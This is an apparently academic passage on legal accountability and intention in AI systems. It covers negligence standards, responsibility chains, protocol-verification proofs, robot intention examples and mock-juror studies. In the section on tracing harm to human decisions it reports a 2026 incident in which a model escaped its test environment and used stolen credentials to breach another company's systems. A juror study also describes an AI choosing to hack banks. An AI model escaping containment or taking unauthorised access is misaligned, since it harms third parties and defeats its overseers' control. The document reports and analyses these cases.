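Investigators who cannot establish what a system intended may not need to. Many lawyers would instead judge the people who built, sold or used the system. Kroll, in *Accountability in Computer Systems*, takes the general position that the creators, operators and controllers of computer systems can and must answer for the results.

### Objective standards of care

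An objective standard compares what people did with what a reasonable person would have done, whatever they were actually thinking. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, want the law to apply such standards to AI. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Present-day AI programs do not have intentions in the way that humans do.
2. If liability depended on intention, people could escape it by using a program.
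3. When the law asks about a person's actual state of mind, the best reasons are to protect liberty and to avoid deterring innocent or valuable conduct.
4. A program has no liberty to protect, and the threat of a lawsuit does not frighten it into silence.
5. Therefore the law should hold AI programs, and so the people and organisations behind them, to objective standards.

American defamation law illustrates the third premise. A public figure who sues over a false statement must show that the speaker knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. This rule leaves some damaging falsehoods unpunished, but a stricter one would discourage people from discussing public affairs. A language model that invents a list of crimes does not fear being sued, so Ayres and Balkin would ask whether its designers took reasonable care over training material, testing, filters and warnings, much as a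 court examines the design of a product.

Under this proposal, the people behind a program would be liable for failing to take reasonable care, even where a human would be liable only for acting purposely, knowingly or recklessly. A publisher could thus face a stricter rule for its software than for its journalists.

The step from the fourth premise to the conclusion is the weakest. Even though a program cannot fear lawsuits, a small developer who would have to pay damages might withdraw a useful product for fear of being sued, which is the kind of harm that subjective standards are meant to prevent. Ayres and Balkin reply that negligence is flexible enough to leave room for useful innovation. Whether that is true depends on how strictly courts apply the negligence standard.

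Where a legal rule requires an intention, Ayres and Balkin would have courts presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. At the junction, a crash is a foreseeable consequence of driving out for both the impatient and the pathological car, and arguably for the reasonable car too, since drivers sometimes signal by mistake. The presumption is easy to apply, but it removes the differences that the methods in the earlier sections are meant to measure.

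### Tracing harm to human decisions

Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different route, starting from the way machine learning works:

1. No system can learn until people have chosen what it should optimise.
2. People also choose its training data, the setting in which it operates, the prompts it receives and the supervision it gets.
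3. Every output therefore results from an unbroken chain of intentional human decisions.
4. Courts already know how to grade people's responsibility by how specific their intentions were and how foreseeable the harm was.
5. Therefore courts can assign liability without deciding whether the machine has intentions of its own.

Hilbert divides the chain into five layers:

| Layer | What people decide | Who usually decides |
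|---|---|---|
| Objective | What the system gains or loses points for | Investors and developers |
| Training | The data, the design of the model and the feedback it receives | Developers |
| Deployment | The audience, the standing instructions and the safeguards | The company offering the service |
| Use | The particular request | Users |
| Aftercare | Whether to watch for harm and correct it | Users and operators |

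At each layer, a court would ask whether the party acted intentionally, whether its conduct caused a foreseeable harm, and what share of the liability it should bear. Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an astronomical number of sides. Someone who makes a die that can land only one way intends the result. An AI company is like the maker of a fair die, because it chooses the odds of the model's words but not the words themselves. The court should therefore ask whether a safer design was available and whether the company warned people about the known risks.

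One of Hilbert's examples is an incident in July 2026, when an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Its operators had switched off safety controls to measure its raw hacking ability. The model escaped its test environment and used stolen credentials to try to score higher. Investigators recovered records of about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. On Hilbert's account, a court does not need to ask whether the model meant to commit a crime, because people gave it the goal and removed the controls.

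The third premise proves less than it seems to, because an unbroken chain of intentional decisions also leads to every pure accident. A bus passenger's decision not to take an empty seat, for example, led to a marriage. The liable parties differ from others in the chain because they could have foreseen the harm, so the argument depends mostly on foreseeability and little on intention. Choosing an objective also does not determine what a system will pursue, as the CoinRun agent showed when it ran past its coin. Hilbert answers that such surprises are still consequences of human choices. In this view, the chain would break only if a system could replace its objective with goals that do not derive from any human input, which no existing system can do.

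Hilbert, who has given expert testimony in lawsuits over social media algorithms and AI, acknowledges that the chain can be hard to follow in practice. One company may supply the data, a second train the model, a third adapt it and a fourth offer it to the public. Victims may also be unable to show which design choice in a large model caused the harm. In such cases, Hilbert proposes that courts presume a defect if the harm is of a foreseeable kind and let the company try to prove otherwise.

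### Blame by proof in security protocols

In computer security, researchers have defined accountability without mentioning states of mind. A security protocol is a fixed exchange of messages for a task such as voting or signing a contract. Many protocols rely on a party that the others have to trust, such as a notary or an election authority. That party has a strong reason not to cheat if the others could prove it.

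*Accountability* (Kuesters, Truderung and Vogt, 2010) proposed a definition of accountability that applies to many kinds of protocol. A judge examines the evidence from a run of the protocol and names the culprits. The protocol provides accountability if the judge is fair and complete. A fair judge never blames a party that followed the protocol. A complete judge blames at least some of those who misbehaved whenever misbehaviour prevents the protocol from achieving its goal. The judge can blame a party for departing from its instructions, whatever the reason.

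But a party can depart from its instructions without doing any harm. Künnemann, Esiyok and Backes (2018), in *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols*, therefore blame only those whose departure caused a violation. They hold a group of parties jointly accountable under three conditions:

- A violation occurred, and everyone in the group departed from the protocol.
- The same violation would have occurred if everyone outside the group had behaved honestly.
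- No smaller part of the group meets the first two conditions.

*Verifying Accountability for Unbounded Sets of Participants* (Morio and Künnemann, 2020) gives the example of a database that a manager can open alone but employees can open only in pairs. If two employees open it and leak the data, they are jointly accountable. If the manager and one employee do so together, only the manager is accountable, because the manager could have caused the leak without help.

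Künnemann and his co-authors' smallest example comes from a hospital. A doctor sends requests for patient files to a central monitor:

```
Doctor:   receive a request
          if it is normal, sign it and send it to the monitor
Monitor:  receive a request and a signature
          if the signature is the doctor's, log the request and carry it out
```

An exceptional request, such as one for the file of another doctor's patient, violates the rule that the monitor should carry out only normal requests. The monitor does not block it, because a doctor may need the file in an emergency. Afterwards, the judge blames the doctor if the log shows that the monitor carried out an exceptional request with the doctor's signature, and otherwise blames nobody.

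To prove that this test always gives the right verdict, Künnemann and colleagues break the claim down into conditions that Tamarin, an automated prover for security protocols, can check. The most important are:

- An attacker who has the doctor's signing key can get an exceptional request carried out.
- Nobody can do so without that key.
- The log shows an exceptional request in the doctor's name only if the attacker controls the doctor or has the key.
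- If the test blames nobody, the monitor has carried out no exceptional request.

The researchers proved that the full set of conditions holds exactly when the verdicts are always right, so any counterexample Tamarin finds to a condition reveals a real flaw in the protocol or the test. Tamarin's analysis covers every possible run, including those in which an attacker intercepts and forges messages.

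Another example shows why evidence has to be part of the design. A sender gives a value to a judge and also to a messenger, who passes it on to the same judge. If the judge receives two different values, either the sender sent different values or the messenger changed one. The judge cannot tell which, and Tamarin found a counterexample to each possible verdict. The researchers then required the sender to sign the value and the messenger to pass on the signature. The messenger can no longer alter the value unnoticed, so any difference is the sender's fault. Tamarin proved this in under two minutes. Road authorities could likewise have a junction's computer sign the warnings it sends to cars, so that neither side could later dispute what the warning was.

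The method also works for automated decisions about people. Joshua Kroll designed a protocol for an authority that uses a secret policy to process documents such as tax returns. The authority first makes a commitment that prevents it from changing the policy later. With each decision, it publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the decision follows from the policy, which remains secret. Künnemann and colleagues extended the protocol so that it also exposes taxpayers who falsely accuse the authority of cheating. Anyone, including a journalist, can act as the judge. Tamarin verified two corrected versions, one in 34 minutes and the other in 97.

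These proofs require a protocol that specifies what each party must do. soid was designed for situations like the one at the junction, where the cars had traffic rules but no complete set of instructions, and the parties may dispute what a reasonable car should have done.

The verdict also depends on which alternative runs the investigator considers. Suppose the hospital adds a second route, on which the chief of medicine must approve exceptional requests. If a doctor and a corrupt chief use this route together, only the doctor is to blame under the three conditions, because the doctor could have sent the request by the first route. Most people would object that the doctor did not use the first route. To blame both, the investigator must compare only runs in which the monitor followed the same steps. Künnemann and colleagues note that causation researchers disagree on how to choose the alternatives.

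Finally, the hospital's test gives the same result for a doctor who looked at a celebrity's file out of curiosity, a doctor who was treating a heart attack, and a doctor whose key was stolen. The proof shows which doctor the hospital should demand an explanation from. The hospital still has to find out what the doctor knew and wanted before deciding how harshly to judge them.

### When the fault lies in the organisation

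Looking for the intention behind a single decision can also distract investigators from the conditions that made an accident likely. The engineering field of system safety has studied accidents in partly automated systems for decades. In a talk that Könighofer and colleagues summarise, Roel Dobbe of TU Delft applied two of its concepts to accountability. A process model sets out the goals, constraints, actions, observations and knowledge that people and software need to operate something safely. A safety control structure describes everything that contributes to safety, from operators, managers and maintenance staff to regulators, legislators and courts. Investigators examine how each of these contributed to the accident, directly or by creating the conditions for it.

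*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) discusses two accidents that show why this matters. In one, in October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise was involved in a collision that left a pedestrian trapped underneath it. The car's sensors had detected and tracked the pedestrian, but its software misclassified the accident as a side collision. The car then pulled over, its standard safety manoeuvre, and dragged the pedestrian along. If investigators had been able to read the car's beliefs and intentions, they would have found that it believed it had been in a side collision and intended to get out of the way. Those innocent states would not explain why the manoeuvre made no allowance for a person under the car.

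The other accident was a fatal 2018 crash involving an Uber test vehicle. Prosecutors found no basis for holding the company criminally liable and charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Federal investigators identified the driver's distraction as the probable cause. Mukherjee and Chang see a risk that legal blame will fall on whichever human was closest to the machine, regardless of how much control that person had. Investigators conducting a system-safety inquiry would also ask why so much depended on one person's attention.

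This approach is better at preventing future accidents than at choosing a defendant. If the structure includes legislators and courts, almost every accident has dozens of contributors, and a company could argue that its own share of the blame is small. A machine's information still matters because it is part of the machine's process model. Investigators of the Cruise accident, for example, had to establish how the software had classified the collision.

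### What a program's purpose can add

Those who want to examine a program's intentions reply that objective standards discard information that the law normally uses. The impatient and the pathological car both fall below any reasonable standard of driving. If a court may ask only whether the driving met that standard, it treats a company whose software took too many risks the same as one whose software sought out victims. Judson, Elacqua and their co-authors built soid to find this difference by examining the program itself. Defenders of objective standards can answer that a court should look for the difference in the company's emails and design documents. That works if the documents exist and are honest, but a company that set out to defraud insurers would have taken care not to write down its plan.

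Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that the law can find an intention without finding a mind. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 Virginia case, a man argued that he had agreed to sell his farm only as a joke. The court rejected his argument based on what his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed. American statutes on electronic commerce recognise contracts that programs make without human review, and courts convict corporations, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay would let courts treat a program's conduct as intentional for a specific legal purpose, while identifiable humans remain responsible for it.

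Ayres and Balkin also let courts ascribe intentions to programs, and both pairs of scholars hold humans liable. They differ over whether courts should ascribe intentions as a general presumption or based on the evidence about a particular program.

Contract law offers a more practical reason to examine a program's states. In 2009, Giovanni Sartor argued for ascribing cognitive states to software in contract law. Suppose a shop accidentally offers a £1,000 laptop for £1, and a buyer's program orders 500 of them before any human notices. In many legal systems, buyers who know that a price is a mistake cannot hold the seller to it. A court could ask whether the program had classified the price as an error, which its records might show. It could also ask what the programmer expected the program to do with such offers, or whether a reasonable buyer would have noticed the mistake. The last test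 is objective and would probably settle this case, but it would help less if the program had information that no reasonable buyer would have had.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that the law can deter a program. They expect AI agents to make many decisions that no human reviews, so penalties for humans will not always prevent harm. A competent agent, conscious or not, would avoid a harmful act if the penalty took away money or computing power that it needed for its goals. They propose a new kind of company that humans would own and AI agents would run, so that courts would have assets to seize. For this to work, the law would have to identify agents with stable goals, which they acknowledge is hard when a program can copy itself, merge with others and disappear.

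### From the machine to its makers

Suppose investigators have shown that a program behaved as if it wanted to cause harm. The program cannot be a defendant, so the finding matters only if it reveals something about a person or a company. Mukherjee and Chang propose a framework for this step, which they call Operational Agency. It uses three features of an AI system as evidence about the people who made or used it:

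| Feature of the system | Where to find it | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Reward functions, objectives and the data used to adapt the model | The people's intentions |
| Predictive processing | Risk scores and warnings that the system produced | What they could have foreseen |
| Safety architecture | Safeguards, constraints and human checks | Whether they took reasonable care |

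If developers reward a system for getting round copyright protection, that is direct evidence that they intended to infringe copyright. If they tell it to maximise users' engagement whatever the consequences and it produces harmful content, that suggests recklessness or negligence instead.

Courts have long used internal documents in the way suggested in the second row. In 1981, a California court relied on Ford's cost-benefit analyses as evidence that the company had known about the dangers of a car's fuel system. Mukherjee and Chang would treat an AI system's logs similarly. If the logs contained a warning that a style of conversation was likely to cause distress, the developer could not claim that the distress was unforeseeable.

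For the third row they draw on a formula from the American judge Learned Hand. People breach their duty of care if they fail to take a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. As an invented example, suppose a better sensor costs £50 per car and would prevent a crash in one car out of a thousand, and each crash causes £200,000 of damage. The expected loss is £200 per car, so leaving out the sensor is a breach.

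The framework avoids one of the problems with inferring a system's own intentions. Although the CoinRun agent's reward didn't reliably predict what the agent would do, it was a good guide to what its developers wanted, which is what matters when they are the defendants. A system's behaviour is less reliable evidence of its developers' intentions, as two of Hilbert's examples show. An online tutoring company's hiring software rejected women over 54 and men over 59, and the company paid $365,000 to settle a discrimination case. Fixed age limits are hard to explain unless somebody chose them. An American health-risk algorithm favoured white patients over sicker black patients. Its designers had used past healthcare costs as a measure of need, and there was no sign of malice. An observer who saw only the results might have suspected deliberate discrimination in both cases. To tell them apart,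 investigators had to know what the designers had told the software to predict or reject.

Some of the framework's inferences go too far. Mukherjee and Chang suggest that developers should count as knowing about risks that their training data describe. A model trained on much of the internet has absorbed warnings about nearly everything, so nearly every harm would become foreseeable. Warnings that the system produced about the specific risk are much better evidence, though companies might respond to their use as evidence by recording fewer of them. Mukherjee and Chang cite a 1932 American decision about tugboats that lacked radios to receive storm warnings. The court held that a whole industry can be careless in failing to adopt an available device. A judge could apply the same reasoning to a company that chose to keep no logs.

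### What claimants and prosecutors have to prove

Most claims for compensation do not require proof of anyone's intention. Könighofer and colleagues report that Rüdiger Wilhelmi explained the basic rules of tort law to the Dagstuhl seminar. A negligence claim requires an injury to a protected interest, a breach of a duty of care and a causal link, while strict liability requires no breach. If a product is too opaque for the victim to prove what went wrong, courts can shift the burden of proof or order the producer to disclose evidence.

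The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, follows this pattern. It expressly covers software and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Claimants must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not fault. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or a causal link once the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely.

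Under these rules, a finding of intention would not change the compensation for the victim of the junction crash, so the makers of the impatient car and the pathological car would owe the same amount. The evidence behind such a finding could still decide the case, because a court has to determine whether the car was as safe as people were entitled to expect. A solver's proof that the car would have driven out whatever the other car signalled is strong evidence of a defect, while proof that it would have waited under every other signal gives the manufacturer some support for a defence. An investigator could therefore use soid in a product liability case without mentioning intention.

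American courts are also examining design. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss a product liability claim in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over the suicide of a 14-year-old who had used the company's chatbot. The judge distinguished the chatbot's design from the ideas it expressed, a distinction that does not depend on what the chatbot intended. The judge was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, and did not decide whether the product was defective.

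Britain has not yet settled how its law should respond. In a 2025 discussion paper on AI, the Law Commission of England and Wales warned of gaps where nobody would be liable for a harm. It raised legal personality for AI systems as one possible response, but a discussion paper does not change what claimants have to prove.

States of mind matter more when the aim is to punish. In *K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms*, a case about the effects of social media on a young user, a jury awarded both compensatory and punitive damages against Meta and Google. According to Hilbert, the jury found that the companies had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud". That finding was about the companies, not their algorithms. Serious crimes also usually require proof of a guilty mind, and here too a program's apparent purpose is only evidence about the people or company behind it.

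Existing law therefore partly answers a question that Judson, Elacqua and their co-authors left open: what should a court do if a programming fault makes a car seem to seek collisions, but the company's files show an innocent aim? The victim could claim compensation for a defective product. The car's behaviour alone would be weak grounds for convicting anyone of causing the crash on purpose. But if tests had revealed the behaviour and the company sold the car anyway, a prosecutor could argue that the company acted recklessly or even knowingly. The case would then depend on who had read the test results, and when.

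## What behaviour can show about intention

Researchers who examine a program's state of mind disagree about what counts as evidence of it. Cano Córdoba and colleagues look at what the agent did and how likely each course of action was to cause the harm. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also need to know what the agent valued.

A courier robot has to deliver a parcel by noon. It can take a shortcut across farmland, take the road or wait at the depot.

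| Choice | Probability of arriving on time | Probability of damaging a fence |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Road | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 |

The robot's makers rewarded it only for punctuality, so it takes the shortcut and breaks a fence on the way. A vandal robot, whose only goal is to damage fences, would take the shortcut too.

### One choice, two robots

The probability of damage ranges from 0 to 0.9 depending on the route, and both robots choose the route where it is highest. Each therefore has an agency of 0.9 and an intention quotient of 1. Under the pedestrian study's thresholds, these scores are evidence of intentional behaviour. That conclusion is right for the vandal but wrong for the courier, which takes the route past the fence only because it is the fastest.

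Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test distinguishes the courier from the vandal because it uses the robots' utilities. If the fence had a 0.9 chance of breaking whatever the robot did, the courier would still take the shortcut, which raises its chance of arriving on time from 0.60 to 0.95, so it did not intend the damage. The vandal would have no reason to prefer the shortcut, so it did intend the damage.

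Before costs are counted, both robots have a blameworthiness of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 relative to the road and 0.9 relative to waiting. Costs can make their blameworthiness differ. Suppose the investigator counts what each robot loses by being late and sets *N*, which controls how much costs matter, to 2. Lateness would have cost the courier 0.35 if it had taken the road and 0.95 if it had waited. Its blameworthiness falls to 0.8 × 1.65/2 = 0.66 relative to the road and 0.9 × 1.05/2 = 0.47 relative to waiting. Under the definition, its overall blameworthiness is the higher figure, 0.66. The vandal loses nothing by being late, so its blameworthiness stays at 0.9. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that the weight of costs is somewhat subjective and that the modeler partly decides what counts as a cost.

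An investigator who has the code but not the utilities could ask a solver whether the robot would have taken the shortcut if there had been no fence. The courier would, but the vandal would have no reason to go anywhere, and would stay at the depot if it had even a slight preference for saving its battery. Without that preference, the vandal might take the shortcut anyway, so a better question is what the robot would do if the fence ran along the road, with the two probabilities of damage swapped. The courier would still take the shortcut, and the vandal would switch to the road.

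Moving the fence also helps the intention quotient distinguish the courier from the vandal. In the new scenario the courier's quotient is 0.1/0.9 = 0.11, so its average over both scenarios is 0.56, which is too low for a verdict of intentional behaviour. The vandal's average is still 1. (Removing the fence would not help, because no policy could then cause damage and the agency would be zero.) But an investigator who varied only the weather and the weight of the parcel could still find a quotient of 1 for the courier, so her choice of scenarios can decide the verdict.

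| Method | What the investigator needs besides the observed choice | Courier | Vandal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention quotient for this delivery | Probabilities for every route | Intentional | Intentional |
| Intention quotient with the fence-moved scenario added | The robot's policy in that scenario as well | Not enough evidence | Intentional |
| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test | The robot's beliefs and utilities | Damage not intended | Damage intended |
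| Solver query with the fence moved | The code, and the idea of asking about the fence | Same route | Follows the fence |
| Reading a BDI agent's memory | Software built to store goals, with honest labels | "Arrive on time" | "Damage the fence" |

### More than one aim

Real agents usually balance several goals. Suppose a robot gains 1 point for arriving on time and *w* points for damaging a fence, where *w* is negative if it dislikes damage. It prefers the shortcut to the road if:

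```
0.95 + 0.9w  >  0.60 + 0.1w,   that is, if  w > −0.44
```

A robot that mildly dislikes breaking fences would therefore also take the shortcut and have an intention quotient of 1. If the fence runs along the road instead, the robot still takes the shortcut as long as *w* is below 0.44. An investigator who sees it take the shortcut in both situations knows only that *w* lies between −0.44 and 0.44.

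To learn more, the investigator needs a situation in which punctuality doesn't affect the robot's choice, such as two equally fast routes, only one of which passes a fence. A robot with even a slight liking for damage would always take the route past the fence, and one with a slight dislike would always avoid it. An indifferent robot might take either. Behaviour can reveal a weak aim, but only if the investigator can find a situation where stronger aims don't determine the choice.

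Formal definitions also differ on weak aims. A robot for which *w* is 0.01 would still slightly prefer the shortcut, because of the damage, if its punctuality were guaranteed. The smallest set of outcomes that explains its choice therefore contains both punctuality and damage. By Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition it intended the damage, although it would have taken the same route had there been no fence. The doctrine of double effect, which forbids any bad aim, would support that verdict. Someone who wants to know whether the robot's liking for damage caused the loss of the farmer's fence would reject it. Cano Córdoba and colleagues leave agents with several conflicting intentions to future work.

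### When the damage is a means

Now suppose the fence stands across the shortcut, so the courier has to break it to get through. The damage is then a means to arriving on time, and lawyers treat means as intended. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, cites an English case from 1960 about a man who bribed a mayor to expose corruption. The court found that he had intended to corrupt a public official, whatever his further purpose.

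Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test can miss this if the investigator compares breaking through only with taking the road and waiting. Even if someone else were certain to break the fence, the courier would still prefer the shortcut to the road, so the damage would not seem to be part of its reason. She has to add a fourth option, driving up to the fence and continuing only if it is already broken. If someone else were certain to break it, this option would be as good as breaking through. The damage was therefore part of the courier's reason for breaking through, and the courier intended it.

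An experiment could make the same distinction without utilities. If the fence had an open gate, the courier would use it, but the vandal would still break the fence.

### Incompetence and false beliefs

So far both robots have chosen the best route for their aims. A badly trained vandal that takes the shortcut half the time and the road half the time causes damage with a probability of 0.5. Its quotient is 0.56, and so is that of a badly trained courier that does the same. Cano Córdoba and colleagues allow for some incompetence by setting the upper threshold below 1, but a lower threshold would also catch more innocent agents. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner work out what the agent would have done otherwise by assuming that it maximises its expected utility. For a clumsy agent, the result may differ from what it would really have done.

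Mistaken beliefs cause errors in both directions. A vandal whose map wrongly places the fence beside the road will take the road. Its quotient of 0.11 would count as evidence of non-intentional behaviour, although it was trying to cause as much damage as it could. English law would treat such a person differently. Ashton points out that, since the Criminal Attempts Act 1981, people can intend the impossible if they believe it to be possible. Conversely, a courier whose map omits the fence has a quotient of 1 for damage it could not foresee.

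Testing more counterfactuals does not fully solve the problem, because the agent's choice in each one also depends on what it believes. If a robot switches to the road when the fence moves there, it may want to hit the fence, or its software may have learned to associate fences with fast, well-kept roads. Partly because their method cannot determine what an agent believes, Cano Córdoba and colleagues claim only "incomplete evidence of intentional behavior".

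Ashton is more optimistic about finding out what an algorithm believed, since investigators can inspect it to see what probability it gave to a harm. But many algorithms never calculate such a probability. Ashton also warns that an algorithm might learn a distorted model of the world that suits its own objective, and so avoid "foreseeing" the harm it causes. Ashton therefore wants a court to have both the agent's own causal model and an accurate one for comparison.

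### Definitions taken from the law

Ashton starts from criminal law because definitions based on psychology or ethics would give programmers less protection in court. Under Ashton's definition, an agent *directly* intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, could observe or infer the result, foresaw that its action might cause it, and aimed at it. The result can be unlikely or unpleasant. For example, a patient who visits the dentist to prevent future toothache may not want the extraction, but still aims at it.

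Ashton suggests testing for an aim by asking whether the agent would have acted differently if the result had been impossible, which is the query with the fence removed. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, like Ward and colleagues, instead ask whether it would have acted differently if the result had been certain to happen anyway. The two tests give the same answer for the courier and the vandal, but not for the robot with a slight liking for damage. That robot would take the shortcut with or without a fence, so by Ashton's test it did not aim at the damage.

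Ashton also defines *oblique* intent, which covers side effects that the agent knows are almost certain. English courts can treat such side effects as intended, even in murder cases. The relevant probability is that of the side effect if the agent achieves its aim, because a bomber should not escape a murder conviction just because the bomb was unreliable. For the courier, the probability of damage given an on-time arrival must lie between 0.89 and 0.95, depending on how often the two happen together. That is high but probably short of the "virtual certainty" that English judges require, so the courier looks reckless at most, and only if it was aware of the risk. Had the probability been 0.999, the courier would have obliquely intended the damage, even with the same aim.

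Agents who are trying to prevent what they cause are an exception. A father who throws his child from a burning house knows the child will be badly hurt, but he is trying to save the child from something worse.

Ashton expects oblique intent to be the more useful category for algorithms. An algorithm that pursues one objective without common sense is more likely to cause harm on the way to its goal than to aim at harm. Oblique intent may also be easier to prove, because the court needs to know only that the agent was aiming at something else, not exactly what.

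In 1960 the House of Lords adopted a simpler rule, that people intend the natural consequences of their actions, meaning those a reasonable person would foresee. The rule resembles the presumption that Ayres and Balkin propose for AI, and it would make the courier guilty of intentional damage. According to Ashton, English law soon abandoned it because it blurred the line between murder and manslaughter. The same blurring would matter when a court uses a program's apparent intention as evidence against its makers, even though the program itself does not face a murder conviction.

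Some conduct is illegal only because of the intention behind it, and how often it occurs can be misleading evidence of that intention. In "spoofing", for example, a trader places orders it intends to cancel, to give a false impression of demand. A legitimate trading algorithm may cancel most of its orders because prices keep changing, while another may cancel no more often than average but place a few orders purely to deceive. Ashton would distinguish them by asking whether the algorithm is worse off when another trader accepts an order before the algorithm can cancel it. Answering this again requires access to the algorithm's objectives, or a test in which cancelling is impossible.

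A court may also decide to examine the programmer's knowledge instead of the program's behaviour. In *Quoine v B2C2*, a 2020 case in Singapore, a software fault at a cryptocurrency exchange led to trades at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange argued that the other side had knowingly exploited its mistake. Because the trading programs were deterministic, the court asked what the programmer of the favoured program had known when setting its emergency price nine months earlier, rather than what the program intended at the time of the trade. It found no proof that the programmer had expected only mistaken traders to accept that price, and it rejected the exchange's argument.

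Gervais and Nay would expect such differences, because the law has always used intention as a tool for allocating blame and managing risk. On that view, there may be no single correct answer to what the courier intended. An engineer deciding whether to recall the robot can rely on the quotient, because the robot damages the farmer's fences whatever its aim. But a prosecutor who wants to show that the makers built a robot that damages property on purpose needs to know that aim.

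### Do people reach the same verdicts?

Ordinary people's judgments of intention matter because English judges generally leave the meaning of "intent" to the jury's good sense. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* cites research suggesting that people share a concept of intention but apply it with known biases. The best known is the Knobe effect, a tendency to call a side effect intentional when it is harmful but not when it is beneficial.

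*Modeling Social Causality and Responsibility Judgment in Multi-Agent Interactions* (Mao and Gratch, 2012) offers the most direct comparison of formal and human verdicts. Its program uses rules from psychology to infer who caused an outcome, who foresaw it, who intended it and who acted under coercion, and then assigns responsibility and blame. Mao and Gratch gave 48 students and staff at an American university short stories about a company whose new initiative harms the environment, and compared their answers with the program's. The average agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

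In one story, the chairman hears about the environmental harm and replies that he only wants to make as much profit as he can. He is in much the same position as the courier. The program concluded that he did not intend the harm, but 10 of 30 participants said that he did. Most participants therefore distinguished the side effect from his aim. Even so, participants blamed him heavily, with an average rating of 5.63 out of 6, compared with 3.00 in a version where the characters did not foresee the harm.

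Mao and Gratch also tested Chockler and Halpern's measure of blame on 27 people, using the firing squad in which only one marksman has a live bullet. Nineteen people blamed all the marksmen, as the measure does, and three blamed only the one with the bullet. When a commander ordered the squad to fire, most people blamed only the commander, as Mao and Gratch's program did. Mao and Gratch counted this as a failure for Chockler and Halpern's measure, which assigns some blame to everyone. That is rather harsh, because the measure gives the commander a blame of 1 and each marksman only 1/10. But it does leave out coercion, which people clearly care about.

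These stories were about humans. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, asked 513 Americans about an agent called Jarvis, who spreads a fertiliser that pollutes groundwater. Jarvis was a human employee, a company or a robot, and either knew about the pollution or did not. Whether Jarvis knew had a large effect on blame. The type of agent made no significant overall difference to how much knowledge or desire participants ascribed to Jarvis. They were as willing to say that the robot *knew* as that it merely "had information". Even when Jarvis knew, the average participant did not think Jarvis *wanted* the pollution, so people also distinguished foresight from desire in a machine.

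Unexpectedly, when people fell ill from the pollution, participants blamed the robot less than the human or the company, and less than a robot that had taken the same risk without hurting anyone. Stuart and Kneer suggest that serious harm may lead people to look for a human who is really responsible. If so, jurors' views of what a machine knew or deserves may depend partly on who else they could blame.

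In a follow-up study, *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, Kneer and Stuart told 347 participants that the robot was aware of a 20 per cent risk of pollution and used the fertiliser anyway. They varied how sophisticated the robot was and whether anyone fell ill. The simplest version had concepts such as "potato" and "dollar" but not "pollution" or "human health". Participants were much less willing to say that this robot knew it was endangering people, and they blamed it less. An intention quotient would be the same for every version, because the action and the probabilities were the same. People seem to require that a robot have some understanding of harm as well as a number for its probability.

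Kneer and Stuart conclude that the decisive capacity is a theory of mind, the ability to form hypotheses about what people think and feel. Their experiment cannot establish this, because the more sophisticated robots also had concepts and an ability to converse that the simpler ones lacked. The experiment measured recklessness only by asking about knowledge of the risk, and the Model Penal Code requires more than that.

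In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave about 160 participants stories in which an AI system hacks bank accounts. The stories varied in who chose the aim and who chose the means. Participants rated how much the AI and its user were to blame, from 0 to 100.

| Who decided what | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
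| The user asked for money and told the AI to hack banks | 47 | 87 |
| The user asked for money and the AI chose to hack banks | 74 | 50 |
| The AI sought power for itself and chose to hack banks | 73 | 49 |

Participants placed much more of the blame on the AI once it chose the means. Giving it a sinister aim of its own then made almost no difference, although the AI's intentions in the last two stories would be quite different under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition. But hacking was a means in both, so the experiment did not test how people judge side effects. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles of human and AI, participants judged the human to be more of a cause even for the same action. A formula that uses only choices, probabilities and utilities cannot account for that difference.

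Other results depend on the situation. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two earlier driving studies. One found less blame for the automated driver when a human and a machine shared the driving and both made mistakes. The other found more blame for automated drivers in every situation it tested.

In their own experiment, the researchers asked 199 American mock jurors to divide the fault for accidents involving generative AI among the victim, the company that deployed the system, its user and the system itself. In one case, a criminal used a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping. About 36 per cent of the jurors assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then told them that the law does not allow this and asked them to divide the fault again. In 27 to 73 per cent of the affected judgments, depending on the method of calculation, jurors moved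 some of the AI's share to the user or the victim instead of giving it all to the company. In many American states a victim's compensation falls in proportion to the victim's own fault, so jurors who start by blaming the machine may end up reducing what the victim receives.

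## Whether the methods reach language-model agents

Researchers demonstrated these methods on short programs, small simulated worlds and models they wrote by hand. Many agents that companies now deploy are large language models connected to software tools and a memory. Suppose one of them controls the courier robot. It receives a text describing the routes, writes some reasoning and calls a tool that sends the robot down the shortcut, where the robot breaks the fence. The investigator has the text, the reasoning and a record of the tool call.

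| Method | What it needs | What the language-model agent offers |
|---|---|---|
| Solver queries | Decision logic as a formula | A formula for the code around the model, but not for the model |
| Intention quotient | A model of the environment and the agent's policy | A policy that the investigator can only sample |
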